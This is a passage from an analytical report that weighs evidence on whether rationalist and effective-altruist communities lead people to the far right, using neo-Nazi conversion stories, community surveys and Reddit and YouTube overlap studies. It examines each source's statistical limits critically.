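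If this is right, each stage prepares people for the next, so it makes little sense to ask which website converted someone. It is also more plausible that a rationalist blog played a modest role. A blog could weaken one belief without persuading anyone of fascism, and its author might be horrified by where the reader went afterwards. But the same is true of any other stage, and if someone passed through six stages before reaching Nazism, any of the six could be to blame.

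Two of the findings describe habits similar to the rationalists' own. The people in these forums thought of themselves as intelligent, rational and committed to research, and they presented their racism as the conclusion anyone would reach after weighing enough evidence. They also named books as the cause of their conversion more often than friends, family or social media influencers. One poster dated the change to reading *Gone with the Wind* at 12 or 13. The resemblance could mean that a community that prizes research prepares people well for the far right, or it could be a selection effect.

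All four collections contain little evidence about neoreaction, the part of the far right with which rationalists have most of their documented ties. The Right Stuff, the Discord servers Bellingcat examined and Patriotic Alternative are all white nationalist or neo-Nazi communities. Someone who went from LessWrong to Yarvin and stopped there would have had little reason to post on a site devoted to antisemitic jokes. Marwick and Furl did include a neoreactionary forum, r/DarkEnlightenment, but it was one of 14 subreddits, and they set out to study how people describe conversion, not to compare the routes into each movement.

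### The path through LessWrong and Slate Star Codex

Critics sometimes share a chart of the routes 44 neo-Nazis took to the far right. One route passes through both of the rationalists' main sites. There are two such charts, each with 44 routes, and they are easy to confuse.

The software developer Matt Ranger made one of these visualizations, *How 44 online facists got "redpilled" online (visualization)*, after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. He used Bellingcat's Discord data and plotted only the online influences, about 65% of the dataset, because including the rest made "an ugly plot".

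The path through the rationalist sites is in the other chart, by Marcus Mann. Users of SneerClub, a Reddit forum that mocks rationalists, discussed it in *Off to see the Wizards*, and one of them traced its data to the SPLC's article about The Right Stuff. A thread on the community site MetaFilter, *Paths to Nazism* (2021), describes what is evidently the same chart and adds the beginning of the route. The person started with Jaron Lanier, a technology writer, and went on to LessWrong and then Slate Star Codex. Next came Steve Sailer, and eventually The Right Stuff. (A MetaFilter user also noticed that the chart still gave its flows of neo-Nazis in terawatt-hours, presumably because nobody had changed the software's default units.)

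The SPLC covered 74 forum posters, and Mann drew paths for 44 of them, presumably because the others did not list their influences in a clear order. A path that starts with Lanier is too odd to be recruiting advice, so it is probably one poster's real history, or at least his memory of it.

The step from Slate Star Codex, a rationalist blog, to the far-right writer Sailer is also believable. A SneerClub user called Sailer a "prolific commenter" on the blog, and others complained that people around it spoke of him approvingly. A reader could therefore have found Sailer's arguments there and gone on to read his own writing.

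Lanier's place at the start of the route shows a limit of this kind of chart, which doesn't distinguish a writer or site that changed someone's politics from one they happened to read along the way. Nobody in either thread thinks that he recruits neo-Nazis. MetaFilter's users assumed that someone had liked his writing, looked for more like it and found LessWrong. The same person may then have gone from LessWrong to Slate Star Codex for the same reason.

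The title of the SneerClub thread includes the word "pathway", but the user who posted it acknowledged in the first lines that this was the path of one Nazi. Another user was glad that most readers don't take it.

### From activists who read the blogs to readers who became activists

One path in 44 is 2.3%, but a single case leaves the rate uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 12%. At the lower end, a sample of 44 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing any such path, and at the upper end it would have only a 2.5% chance of containing one or none. At 12%, the chance of none is 0.88⁴⁴, or 0.36%, and the chance of exactly one is 44 × 0.12 × 0.88⁴³, or 2.16%, which add up to about 2.5%.

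So the true share of people who came this way could be one in a thousand or one in eight. Even this range assumes the 44 were a random sample of far-right forum users, but they were people who answered two threads on one site in one week.

A bigger difficulty is that 2.3% answers the wrong question. It is the share of activists who had read the blogs. Critics who warn people away from the blogs need the share of readers who became activists. A MetaFilter user put the missing question as "if you read Y, how likely are you to get to X?" To get from one to the other, one has to know how many activists and how many readers there are:

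share of readers who took the path = (share of activists who took it × number of activists) ÷ number of readers

Nobody has good figures for how many people use far-right forums or read the two blogs, so this example assumes that forums like The Right Stuff have 50,000 users and that 500,000 people have read the blogs. Then 2.3% of the forum users is 1,150 people, or 0.23% of the blogs' readers (about one in 435). Using the ends of the interval instead of 2.3% gives a range of 0.01% to 1.2% of readers. The result depends just as much on who counts as a reader. If only 50,000 people read the blogs regularly and all 1,150 were among them, the share would be 2.3%.

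The inversion does not always favour the rationalists. Two of the 44 paths began with the podcaster Joe Rogan, twice as many as passed through LessWrong. But Rogan's audience is enormous. If he had 10 million listeners, the same calculation would give 0.02% of them, a tenth of the figure for the blogs' readers. Another MetaFilter commenter argued that a name with a small audience that keeps appearing on such lists deserves more suspicion than a famous one. LessWrong has a small audience but appears only once, and a comparison between one person and two could easily have come out the other way.

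Even if the 0.23% figure were exactly right, and 230 of every 100,000 readers had ended up on a far-right forum through the blogs, we would need a comparison to judge whether that is a lot. The comparison group would be people who have never opened either blog but are similar to the readers in age, sex, education, interests and earlier politics.

If 230 of every 100,000 similar people who did not read the blogs also ended up on far-right forums, the same rate as readers, the blogs would appear to have made no difference, and the readers who converted would probably have found another way in. If the figure for non-readers were only 50, there would be 180 more converts per 100,000 among readers, or 900 more among the half million. The critics would then have a strong case, provided the two groups were alike. If the figure were 500, reading the blogs would seem to protect people, even though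 1,150 neo-Nazis could truthfully say they had come through LessWrong.

Researchers making that comparison would also have to count readers who joined the far right by some other route, because leaving them out would make the blogs look safer than they were. Someone might, for example, have read Alexander for years, been converted by a friend, and never thought to mention the blog.

A collection of conversion stories, however large, cannot supply the figure for people who never read the blogs. If Mann had charted 44,000 paths and 1,000 of them had run through LessWrong, the 2.3% would be very precise, but it would still not show how many similar people reached the same forums without LessWrong.

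### How people tell red pill stories

The stories may also be untrue. The far-right forum Fascist Forge gave new members a loose template that invited them to describe their "ideological journey". The researchers Lee and Knott studied 354 of the resulting posts and, as Karas reports, accepted that some might be entirely made up. They still thought the posts were worth reading, because newcomers learned from each other how a fascist is supposed to describe becoming one.

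Much earlier research on religious converts also found that they use real events from their own lives, but choose and interpret them with ideas they learned from the group after joining. The sociologist Kathleen Blee saw this in the 1990s among women in American racist groups, who later found racial meaning in events that had not seemed to have any. One of the men in Patriotic Alternative now blames immigration for a period when he was homeless. He may remember that period accurately and still be wrong that it made him a nationalist.

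The group's members know the conventional story well enough to remark on how far their own differ from it. In that story, someone starts out ignorant, watches increasingly extreme videos, struggles painfully with the "Jewish question", and finally joins the organisation. A year spent reading about statistics and AI has no obvious place in it, so a man who had spent a year that way might leave it out. Karas also found the stories partly by searching for words such as "awakening", which would have favoured conventional ones.

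Karas argues that active members speak without the "inhibitions and distortions" of repentant former extremists, on whom most earlier research relied. Former members have reasons to blame somebody else for what they became, but active members have motives too. They are talking to fellow believers, they know that journalists and the security services may be listening, and they want to seem brave and clever. Marwick and Furl point out that people tell such stories for an audience, and that researchers can't simply take them as true.

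Activists who want to impress others may overstate or understate the influence of rationalist blogs. A neo-Nazi who wants to look like an independent thinker may credit a demanding blog or books rather than the cartoons he actually watched. On a forum where users sneer at their earlier, milder opinions, he may just as easily leave the blog out of his story because it embarrasses him.

Some activists have also picked up their critics' vocabulary. A regional organiser in Wales told listeners, "People say, 'Oh, the pipeline [and] whatnot isn't real'. No, it is real!" His own experience may have convinced him, but by then newspapers and researchers had spent years explaining the far right with pipelines and rabbit holes. Recruits' agreement with the theory is weaker evidence for it if they have already read about it.

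Marwick and Furl had no record of the same people over time, so they could not check people's stories against what they had believed years earlier. Old posts and viewing histories sometimes allow that check, but neither they nor the person's own account can establish what would have happened otherwise. One London activist, who calls himself Horus, said YouTube's autoplay had taken him to a video on the British National Party's channel. "I would never have clicked on that", he said. He had gone to YouTube that day to look up "cultural Marxism", the far right's name for a supposed left-wing plot against the West. Someone already searching for that might well have found the video, or another like it, a week later.

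## What surveys show about the communities' politics

Surveys sample people who read the blogs and forums or belong to the movements around them, whereas conversion stories start with people who are already on the far right. Most of these surveys cover blog readers or effective altruists, and only one covers AI-safety researchers.

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong's readers since 2009, with some gaps. It drew 1,090 people in 2011, peaked at 3,083 in 2016 and fell to 279 in 2024. About 15% of those who gave a profession in 2024 worked or studied in AI, up from 3% in 2014, but the question did not separate safety research from other AI work.

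Scott Alexander's surveys of the readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, get far more responses. *ACX Survey Results 2022* covers 7,341 respondents and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975. The research group Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents in 2024. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran the survey of AI-safety researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 people.

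### Political labels

In the LessWrong rows below, "left" combines liberals, social democrats, socialists, communists, greens and syndicalists. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Survey | People | Question | Left | Libertarian | Conservative or right | Neoreactionary, reactionary or alt-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2011 | 1,090 | One of five labels | 62% | 32% | 2.8% | – |
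| LessWrong 2014 | 1,503 | One of five labels, then a longer list (used for the last column) | 67% | 25% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| LessWrong 2022 | 186 | One label, or write one in | 52% | 34% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| LessWrong 2023 | 558 | One label from a long list | 67% | 25% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| LessWrong 2024 | 279 | One label from a long list | 64% | 28% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten 2024, all readers | about 6,000 | Ten-point scale from left to right | almost 70% | – | – | – |
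| Astral Codex Ten 2024, effective altruists only | part of the above | One label from a list | about 80% | 15% | 4% | under 1% each |
| EA Survey 2024 | 2,078 | Left to right, with libertarian as a separate choice | 70% | 7.3% | 4.5% | – |
| Berg and colleagues 2024, alignment researchers | about 125 | Political self-description | 55% | – | 4 people | – |

Each of these groups has a left-of-centre majority and few conservatives. Conservatives are much more common among Americans as a whole. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint poll results*, from late 2024, 7% of adult citizens called themselves far right, 16% right and 11% centre-right.

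The labels don't mean quite the same thing, though. Nearly a fifth of Republicans told YouGov they were far right, and most of them have probably never heard of the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin. LessWrong's readers are younger than the average American, about nine in ten were born male, and half live outside the United States. A fair comparison would be with young male graduates who work with computers.

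In *the general social survey and the acx survey*, the organiser of recent LessWrong censuses compared Alexander's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults. Alexander's readers rated their politics on a ten-point scale, while the General Social Survey used seven points. The organiser converted one scale to the other by a method they call statistically unsound in the post, so the political chart is not much use.

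Hardly anyone in the general population is a neoreactionary, so even a share of 1% or 2% on LessWrong is probably many times the share among Americans at large. On the longer list in the 2014 census, 29 people chose "neoreactionary" and only 23 chose "conservative". That is unusual for a forum, and critics were right to notice it. By 2024 the balance had reversed, with 13 conservatives and 3 reactionaries.

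### Have the communities moved to the right?

The censuses show no clear trend, partly because the organisers kept changing the question. In 2014 they renamed the "socialist" option "social democratic" without changing its description, and about 8% of respondents switched to it from "liberal". In 2022 they allowed write-in answers, which seems to have split the vote. Libertarians were the largest group that year, but liberals overtook them again once the write-in option was removed. The apparent jump to the left between 2022 and 2023, from 52% to 67%, is therefore probably due more to the change in the question than to a change in readers' views.

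The conservative share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, returning to roughly its 2014 level, but the number of conservatives rose only from 10 to 13, and the 2024 sample was smaller. The reactionary share has drifted down slightly. In 2024, 3 of the 258 people who chose a label were reactionaries, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 3.4%. That sample is too small to rule out that the real share has halved or nearly doubled since 2014.

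Some members think they have seen a shift anyway. In *jenn's Shortform* (2025), the LessWrong user jenn describes a small but noticeable one: more approving links to Richard Hanania, more faith in free markets, and a worry about falling birth rates that seemed to be reopening arguments about abortion and gay rights. Another user, Buck, had looked at several years of the census and found the liberal share steady. jenn agreed that rationalists were still very progressive, but suggested that the right-wing share might have grown from 15% to 20% in ten years. Buck answered that such a small change could easily be due to chance.

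Buck has a point about the recent censuses. If 20% of readers were right-wing, a random sample of 258 would put the figure between 15% and 25% about 95% of the time. But most of what jenn noticed concerned what people link to and argue about, and that can change while everyone reports the same political label on the census, as when a liberal starts sharing Hanania's essays.

The share of Alexander's readers with a favourable opinion of Donald Trump rose from 4.3% in 2024 to 7.4% in 2025, which Alexander attributed to Trump's election victory. In a sample of about 6,000, that is a rise from roughly 260 people to 440, too large to be chance, although the respondents were not all the same people in both years. Liking a president who has just won a national election is also very different from joining the far right.

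The 2025 survey also casts doubt on a common way of judging the blog. Alexander had the impression from his comment section that readers wanted the harshest possible punishments for crime. In the survey, 86% wanted no jail time at all for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for somebody caught ten times. Critics who judge the readership by its comments will place it too far to the right. (Newcomers who read the comments, however, will meet the harsher crowd.)

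Among respondents to the survey behind Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024*, those who identified with LessWrong were slightly further left than the rest and considerably less likely to be conservative, neoreactionary or alt-right, according to an analysis posted on the EA Forum. Among those who identified as effective altruists, only 3 people chose "alt-right" and 5 chose "neoreactionary". Any far-right presence among Alexander's readers was mostly outside the two movements closest to AI safety.

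The same analysis shows how much the results depend on who is surveyed and how the scale is designed. About 16% of the effective altruists who read Alexander placed themselves on the right half of his ten-point scale, whereas under 3% of those in the 2022 EA Survey placed themselves on the right. Alexander's readers may well be more conservative than other effective altruists. But his scale also has no midpoint, so centrists had to pick a side, and most of the 16% chose one of the two points nearest the centre.

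### The one survey of AI-safety researchers

Berg and colleagues found that about 55% of the alignment researchers they surveyed were progressive to some degree. Four were conservative. The rest held various other positions, including many unusual ones that they had written in. The researchers as a group valued compassion highly and tradition little, and they differed widely in how much they valued liberty.

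Berg and colleagues worried that the field has too few conservatives, which they thought could cause it the kind of trouble it has caused universities, especially as more safety work turns to policy. Critics of the pipeline fear instead that the community leads people to the far right, and nothing in these results supports that.

But the sample is weak. Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, so a university researcher who never reads the site was unlikely to see the survey. They also promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 people, 37 of whom chose AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers start research projects. One respondent, who had heard about the survey through the camp and wanted it to get the money, later wondered whether they counted as an alignment researcher. However,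 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

Even a perfectly random sample of 125 people could miss a few extremists. If 2.4% of the field were on the far right, a sample of that size would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.976¹²⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even if none of the 125 respondents had been on the far right, a 2.4% share, or about 26 people in a field of about 1,100, would be hard to rule out. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also reports a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, but the EA Survey is eight times as large and a better guide to that movement.

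### Beliefs about race

These labels don't show what a person thinks about race and intelligence. The 2014 LessWrong census had a separate question on that topic, and 1,321 people rated their belief in "human biodiversity" from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93, just under the midpoint. At least a quarter answered 4 or 5, and at least a quarter answered 1 or 2.

About 330 people, a quarter of 1,321, believed in human biodiversity. In the whole census, only 67 people called themselves conservative and 29 neoreactionary. Even if these were 96 different people and all of them believed in human biodiversity, more than 230 believers, or seven in ten, must have chosen some other label. Most of the readers who accepted the idea must therefore have been liberals, libertarians or social democrats.

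This is the most damaging survey result for the rationalists, and it fits Alexander's private email from the same year, in which he took the idea seriously despite calling himself an opponent of neoreaction. Defending LessWrong on the grounds that only 2% of its readers were neoreactionaries leaves out the larger number who were sympathetic to scientific racism. The phrase is vague, though, and some respondents may have given it a 4 because they thought the subject deserved research. The figures are also twelve years old and describe readers of a forum, few of whom worked on AI.

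People who rated human biodiversity highly tended to be less favourable to feminism (a correlation of −0.36), social justice (−0.34) and immigration (−0.26). They leaned to the right of other readers, but the link was loose. A correlation of −0.36 means that opinions of feminism accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings of human biodiversity.

The same census included a question about the mission of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and most readers approved of it. The organisers published a long list of correlations, down to about 0.1, but none between approval of the institute's mission and belief in human biodiversity. If the list is complete, you could predict almost nothing about a reader's views on race from their concern about AI safety. If concern about AI were itself drawing people towards scientific racism, the two should have been at least slightly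 correlated.

Newer data on such questions are harder to study because in 2025 Alexander removed from the public dataset some political questions that people could get into trouble for answering honestly. This protects his readers, but outsiders are least likely to see the answers most relevant to this report. He offers fuller data to researchers who write and explain why they need it.

### Joke answers and hidden ones

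A survey finding that 1% of respondents are neoreactionaries may reflect only jokes and misread questions. Alexander coined the term "lizardman's constant" for the few percent of people who will give an absurd answer to almost any poll, after a 2013 survey in which 4% of Americans said that lizard people controlled the world.

In their 2023 census, LessWrong's organisers tested for joke answers by asking readers for the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Of the 513 people who answered, two said it was practically certain and another gave the obviously unserious figure of 69.42%, a joke rate of about 0.6%. Six people in the census called themselves reactionaries. If people joked about their politics at the same rate, about three of those six could have been joking. In 2022 the organisers had asked about lizard people, and nobody put the odds above 7%.

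The constant therefore varies, and a critic could fairly object to subtracting 4% from a small number and concluding that no extremists are left. Some of the neoreactionaries on LessWrong were certainly sincere, since they wrote long posts explaining their views. But one person in the 2024 census described their politics as "specifically me-led monarchist", and 1.3% of Alexander's readers in 2025 chose the death penalty for a repeat shoplifter. It is unclear how many of these respondents were serious.

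Concealment, by contrast, would make the censuses undercount the far right. Someone who hides his politics, as Anissimov did, might skip a survey or call himself a libertarian on it. If people on the far right were five times less likely than others to answer the LessWrong census and admit their views, the 1.2% who called themselves reactionaries in 2023 would represent nearly 6% of readers. The far right would be a majority only if its members were more than 80 times less likely to do so. That is far-fetched, so the censuses rule out a mostly far-right readership, unless very large numbers of alt-right readers hid under other labels.

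Even 1% of the 500,000 readers assumed in the earlier example would be 5,000 people, enough to fill a comment section or several conferences.

### Newcomers, old hands and people who leave

If these communities pulled people to the right, long-standing members should be further right than newcomers. The last two LessWrong censuses could be read as evidence of this. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who had taken an earlier census rose from 31% to 52%, and the conservative share rose from 2% to 5%, though far fewer people took part in 2024.

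The numbers could look the same even if nobody had changed their mind. As with the crowd at Manifest, the conservative share would rise if everyone else left sooner. Longer-standing members may also have been different when they joined, since a forum that drew neoreactionaries in 2012 could draw machine-learning students ten years later. The census's organiser had the same difficulty judging whether rationality courses work, and noted that it wasn't realistic to test this by paying random strangers to spend six years on LessWrong.

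The EA Survey has avoided part of this problem by following the same people over time. The share of respondents who lean left fell from about 77% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, while the share who lean right rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. An EA Forum user suggested that left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey's team checked this by matching respondents who took part in both years.

Of the people who called themselves left, centre-left or centrist in 2022, 574 could be matched to a political view they gave in 2024. About a quarter of those on the left had moved to the centre-left, and 11% of the centre-left had moved to the centre. Six of the 574 had moved to the centre-right, and none had moved to the right. If the 574 were typical, at most about 0.5% of such members move as far as the right in two years.

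This is the best survey evidence against a pipeline to the far right in effective altruism, because it follows individuals and starts with people who were not on the right. The form had no "far right" option, so anyone who had moved there would have had to choose "right", "libertarian" or "other". Seven people moved from the left or the centre to "libertarian" and nine to "other", and the survey does not show what they meant by those answers.

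About three-quarters of respondents on the left, centre-left and centre in 2022 had no matching response in 2024. Many had skipped the survey that year or used a different email address. The rate was similar across these three groups, which counts against the theory of a left-wing exodus. It was higher on the right, where 67 of 79 people had no match, though that group is small.

The 2024 survey almost certainly missed anyone who had left effective altruism for the far right. The three groups lost 1,728 people in total. If 17 of them (about 1%) had become white nationalists, the survey's figures would be the same.

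The LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten surveys both sample whoever is reading at the time, so they can't show how many readers became neoreactionaries and left. A steady 1% could be the same few people every year or a succession of converts who soon leave. For example, a forum might have 10,000 readers, including 100 neoreactionaries who each leave after a year for a more congenial site and are replaced by other readers who convert. Every survey would find 1%, but over ten years 1,000 people would have gone from the forum to the far right.

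## Shared audiences and the movement of users between forums

Surveys miss people who leave a community, but comment archives may still show where they went. Researchers can use an account's posting history to check whether it posted on a far-right forum after posting on a rationalist one. Several teams have traced millions of accounts this way on YouTube and Reddit. They studied the audiences of political YouTubers, anti-feminist communities and hateful forums, and none reports a result for rationalists or AI-safety researchers. Their work shows how large such movements can be among other groups, and how much the results depend on the researchers' choices.

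### Measuring an overlap

A hypothetical discussion site has 1,000,000 users. Forum A, which is about reasoning, has 20,000 of them. Forum B, which is far-right, has 4,000, and 400 people use both. The figures below are all correct, but each would suit a different headline.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's users | 400 ÷ 20,000 | 2% | Hardly anyone on the reasoning forum uses the far-right one |
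| Share of B's users | 400 ÷ 4,000 | 10% | One in ten far-right users is also on the reasoning forum |
| Jaccard index | 400 ÷ 23,600 | 1.7% | The two communities are almost entirely separate |
| Ratio to chance | 400 ÷ 80 | 5 | Users of the reasoning forum are five times as likely as the average user to be on the far-right one |

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared users by the number who use either forum, which here is 20,000 + 4,000 − 400. It stays low whenever one forum is much bigger than the other, so even if all 4,000 users of B also used A, the index would be only 20%. Researchers therefore often also report the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared users by the size of the smaller forum. In this example it is 10%, and it would reach 100% if every user of B also used A.

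The ratio to chance compares the actual number of shared users with the number expected if using A had nothing to do with using B. A's 20,000 users are 2% of the site's total, so chance predicts that about 2% of B's 4,000 users, or 80 people, would use both. The actual number is 400, five times as many. But suppose only 100,000 people on the site ever discuss politics or ideas, and both forums draw all their users from that group. Chance would then predict 20,000 × 4,000 ÷ 100,000 = 800 shared users, twice the actual number. A critic who says that reasoning forums attract the far right needs to compare A's users with others in that smaller group, because a comparison with everyone on the site may only show that both forums attract people who argue online.

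The design of an overlap tool determines which forum's users the percentages are based on, and people using the tool may not notice. The programmer minimaxir (2016), in *reddit related subreddits*, ranked the communities related to a subreddit by the share of each community's users who also post in that subreddit. If 10% of B's users post in A and 2% of A's users post in B, someone who looks up A sees B at 10%, while someone who looks up B sees A at 2%. The method tends to rank small, specialised communities highest, which suited its purpose. A search from r/aww, a popular forum for cat pictures, found several that minimaxir had never heard of.

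The same confusion arose among users of The Motte, the site that grew out of the Slate Star Codex culture-war thread. In a discussion called *Are there any other non-reddit forums you guys use?*, one user thought their community's overlap with the programmers' forum Hacker News was "higher than you'd expect". Another replied that the overlap was small because Hacker News was "much much larger", although "a lot of us browse there". Both could be right if the first meant the share of Motte users who use Hacker News and the second meant the share of Hacker News users who use The Motte.

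A low percentage of shared users may also be normal. *The entangled dynamics leading to the sedimentation of polarisation on political Reddit* covers 11 large political subreddits over 16 years, and according to a summary of the paper, even communities on the same side of politics interacted very little. An overlap of 2% between a rationalist forum and a far-right one could therefore be fairly large for Reddit. Judging this would require the same figure for many other pairs of forums.

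### Rationalists on the maps of Reddit

Several researchers have mapped Reddit by shared commenters. According to FlowingData's *Subreddit math with r/The_Donald helps show topic breakdowns*, Trevor Martin of FiveThirtyEight compared 50,323 subreddits using 1.4 billion comments from 2015 and 2016. His tool lets people "subtract" one community from another to see what is left. In VOX-Pol's *New digital methods can be used to analyse linguistic terms*, a researcher used it on r/The_Donald, a large forum for Donald Trump's supporters, to test whether the alt-right was several separate groups that Trump's campaign had brought together. If it was, an overlap between rationalists and r/The_Donald would reveal little about whether the shared users were white nationalists, conspiracy theorists or people who enjoyed the jokes.

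Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, drew a more elaborate map from 5.1 billion comments posted on Reddit by 34.7 million accounts up to the end of 2018. They positioned the 10,006 largest subreddits so that those with similar commenters lie close together, without using the text of the comments. To find a left-right direction, they took the difference between the positions of r/democrats and r/Conservative and averaged it with the differences between nine similar pairs. They then scored every community by how far it lies in that direction. Among 50 communities that described themselves as for or against one side of politics, the scores matched the descriptions closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

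Two communities can be close on this map without sharing any users. Waller and Anderson explain that r/trucks and r/golf might be close if both shared many users with r/AskMen. A rationalist forum could likewise be close to a far-right one because both attract young men who also post about programming or video games. Critics who cite such a map as evidence of overlap should therefore also count the shared accounts.

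No study or overlap tool appears to have published a figure for the user overlap between any far-right forum and LessWrong, r/slatestarcodex, r/TheMotte or an AI-safety forum. Waller and Anderson's article names none of these, but it does name r/new_right, whose moderators described it as a forum for neoreaction and the Dark Enlightenment, among other things. r/slatestarcodex was busy enough that it may well be among the article's 10,006 communities, so the data for comparing it with r/new_right probably exist. r/TheMotte opened in 2019, too late to be included. A public map of shared commenters might also include some of these forums, but its guide, anvaka.pages.dev's *How the similarity map works*, describes it as a "historical lens" rather than a picture of Reddit today.

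The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *De-sneering my life*, recalled that the culture-war thread on r/slatestarcodex drew thousands of comments a week from leftists, libertarians and moderates "but also alt-righters, neoreactionaries, and white nationalists". Aaronson admires Alexander's blog, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the far right's presence. His account is good evidence that the forum hosted such people and shared some users with the far right, but it doesn't show what share of the thread they made up or which forum they had used first. The only path from these sites to the far right recorded in any collection of such data is still the one described by a single neo-Nazi, which *Off to see the Wizards* discusses.

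### From the "intellectual dark web" to the alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of movement towards the far right. It examined whether people who commented on milder political channels later commented on alt-right ones.

The two milder groups were the alt-lite and the "intellectual dark web", a loose set of academics and podcasters that includes Sam Harris, Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan. Members of the intellectual dark web discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Their audience is probably more like the rationalists' than any other in these studies, although it is far larger.

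The team began with published lists of people in each group, then found more channels through keyword searches and YouTube's own links between channels. Two researchers watched at least five minutes of each added channel and labelled it. They agreed about 76% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. They kept the alt-right label for the most extreme channels and labelled channels on the border between the intellectual dark web and the alt-lite as alt-lite. The final set had 85 intellectual dark web channels, 112 alt-lite and 84 alt-right. For comparison, they added 68 media channels, including Vox, the Guardian and Cosmopolitan. Almost six million accounts had left about 72 million comments on these channels.

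The overlap between the channels' audiences was large and growing. In 2018, about half of commenters on alt-right channels also commented on alt-lite channels, and about half commented on intellectual dark web channels. The overlap was less striking when measured by the Jaccard index, with the alt-lite and intellectual dark web audiences about as similar to the media channels' audience as to the alt-right's.

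To study movement, the team identified people who had commented on the milder channels and no others in the dataset during a given period. They then looked for comments by the same accounts on alt-right videos in later years, counting one or two such videos as light exposure, three to five as mild and six or more as severe. They did the same for people who had commented only on media channels.

Of the people who commented only on the milder channels in 2017, about 12% had commented on an alt-right video by 2018. Across the groups that the team began following from 2013 onwards, about 8% commented on alt-right videos occasionally and 3% to 4% did so more often. For the media audience, the figures were about 4% and less than 1%. So people from the milder channels were more than twice as likely as the media audience to comment on alt-right videos at all, and at least three times as likely to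 do so repeatedly.

The percentages leave out everyone the team could no longer find. The team counted a little over 60,000 people who moved, which is about 5% of the 2017 group's 1,251,674 members. The 12% figure implies that only around 500,000 of those members were still commenting on any of the channels a year later. The rest may have lost interest, opened new accounts or gone to sites the team was not watching. If they lost interest, 5% is the fairer figure, but if many of them went to openly neo-Nazi sites, both figures are too low.

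The share is much larger when counted back from the alt-right audience. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels, while no more than 6% had come from the media audience. An article about the study could lead with either 40% or 5%, since both figures describe movement in the same direction.

The results for the intellectual dark web alone are less alarming. Of the people who commented only on its channels in 2017, about 6% went on to the alt-right, compared with about 12% of those who commented only on the alt-lite. The rate for the media audience was just under 5%, and Ribeiro and colleagues observe that the intellectual dark web's audience behaved more like the media audience than the alt-lite's did. In the earliest group, from 2006 to 2012, the intellectual dark web and alt-lite audiences had both moved at a rate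 of around 15%. Critics who expect rationalist blogs to resemble Harris's podcast could cite that early figure, though defenders could respond with the later one.

The media channels are a weak comparison. Someone who comments on Cosmopolitan's videos may have no interest in political argument, whereas nearly everyone who comments on Ben Shapiro's does. The study describes the media channels as a sanity check and did not try to match their commenters with similar people on other channels. Part of the gap could therefore be a selection effect, and the study doesn't show how much.

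### Anti-feminist communities on two platforms

*Are Anti-Feminist Communities Gateways to the Far Right?* (Mamié, Ribeiro and West, 2021) applied the same approach to the "manosphere", a collection of communities that blame feminism for men's troubles. The study divided it into men's rights activists, pick-up artists, incels (men who believe they are doomed to be alone) and Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW), who want to live apart from women. It covered more than 300 million comments on YouTube and Reddit.

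Two annotators labelled the new YouTube channels and agreed on about 92% of them. To find alt-right subreddits, the team searched for posts mentioning "Alt-right" in two forums where people report or oppose hate on Reddit. The search produced 65 candidates. The team inspected each for at least three minutes and kept 59. These had about 1.1 million users between them, so they must have included many people who were not white nationalists.

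On Reddit, the comparison group was users of 17 gaming subreddits, a better comparison than Cosmopolitan because gaming forums are also mostly male. On YouTube, the comparison group was again users of the media channels. As in the earlier study, the percentages below refer to people who stayed active.

| Starting community and platform | Period when they started | Later commented in alt-right spaces | Comparison |
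|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rights activists, Reddit | 2017 | about 24% | 5% (gaming) |
| Whole manosphere, YouTube | 2006–2012 | 15.7% | 13.4% (media) |
| MGTOW, YouTube | 2016 | 21.9% | under 10% (media) |
| Whole manosphere, YouTube | 2016 | 12.7% | 15.1% (alt-lite) |

Elsewhere the paper gives the figure for MGTOW commenters from 2016 as 25.1%. Both figures are well above the alt-lite's, but the discrepancy is a reason not to put much weight on the decimals.

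Movement towards the alt-right varied by community and platform. On both Reddit and YouTube, men's rights activists and MGTOW moved towards it more than the comparison groups did. Pick-up artists did so only on Reddit. The four communities have much in common yet behaved differently, so it is risky to assume that readers of LessWrong behave like any of them, or even like readers of r/slatestarcodex.

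Pick-up artists and incels also show why measuring overlap can't replace measuring movement. On Reddit, each group shared about as many users with the alt-right as a random sample of Redditors did, or fewer. Yet their members later appeared in alt-right forums at rates similar to those of the other manosphere groups. Mamié and colleagues conclude that sharing an audience with a community is different from being a gateway to it. Some people may have moved indirectly, for example from pick-up artistry to MGTOW and then to the alt-right. An overlap study that found few far-right users on a rationalist forum would not rule out a similar indirect route.

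The figures also vary between studies. Ribeiro and colleagues put the overlap coefficient between the alt-lite and the alt-right at about 50% in 2018, while Mamié and colleagues put it at 70.5%, although they reused the earlier team's YouTube data. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from a small change in the list of channels or in the counting rules.

### Movement among hateful forums

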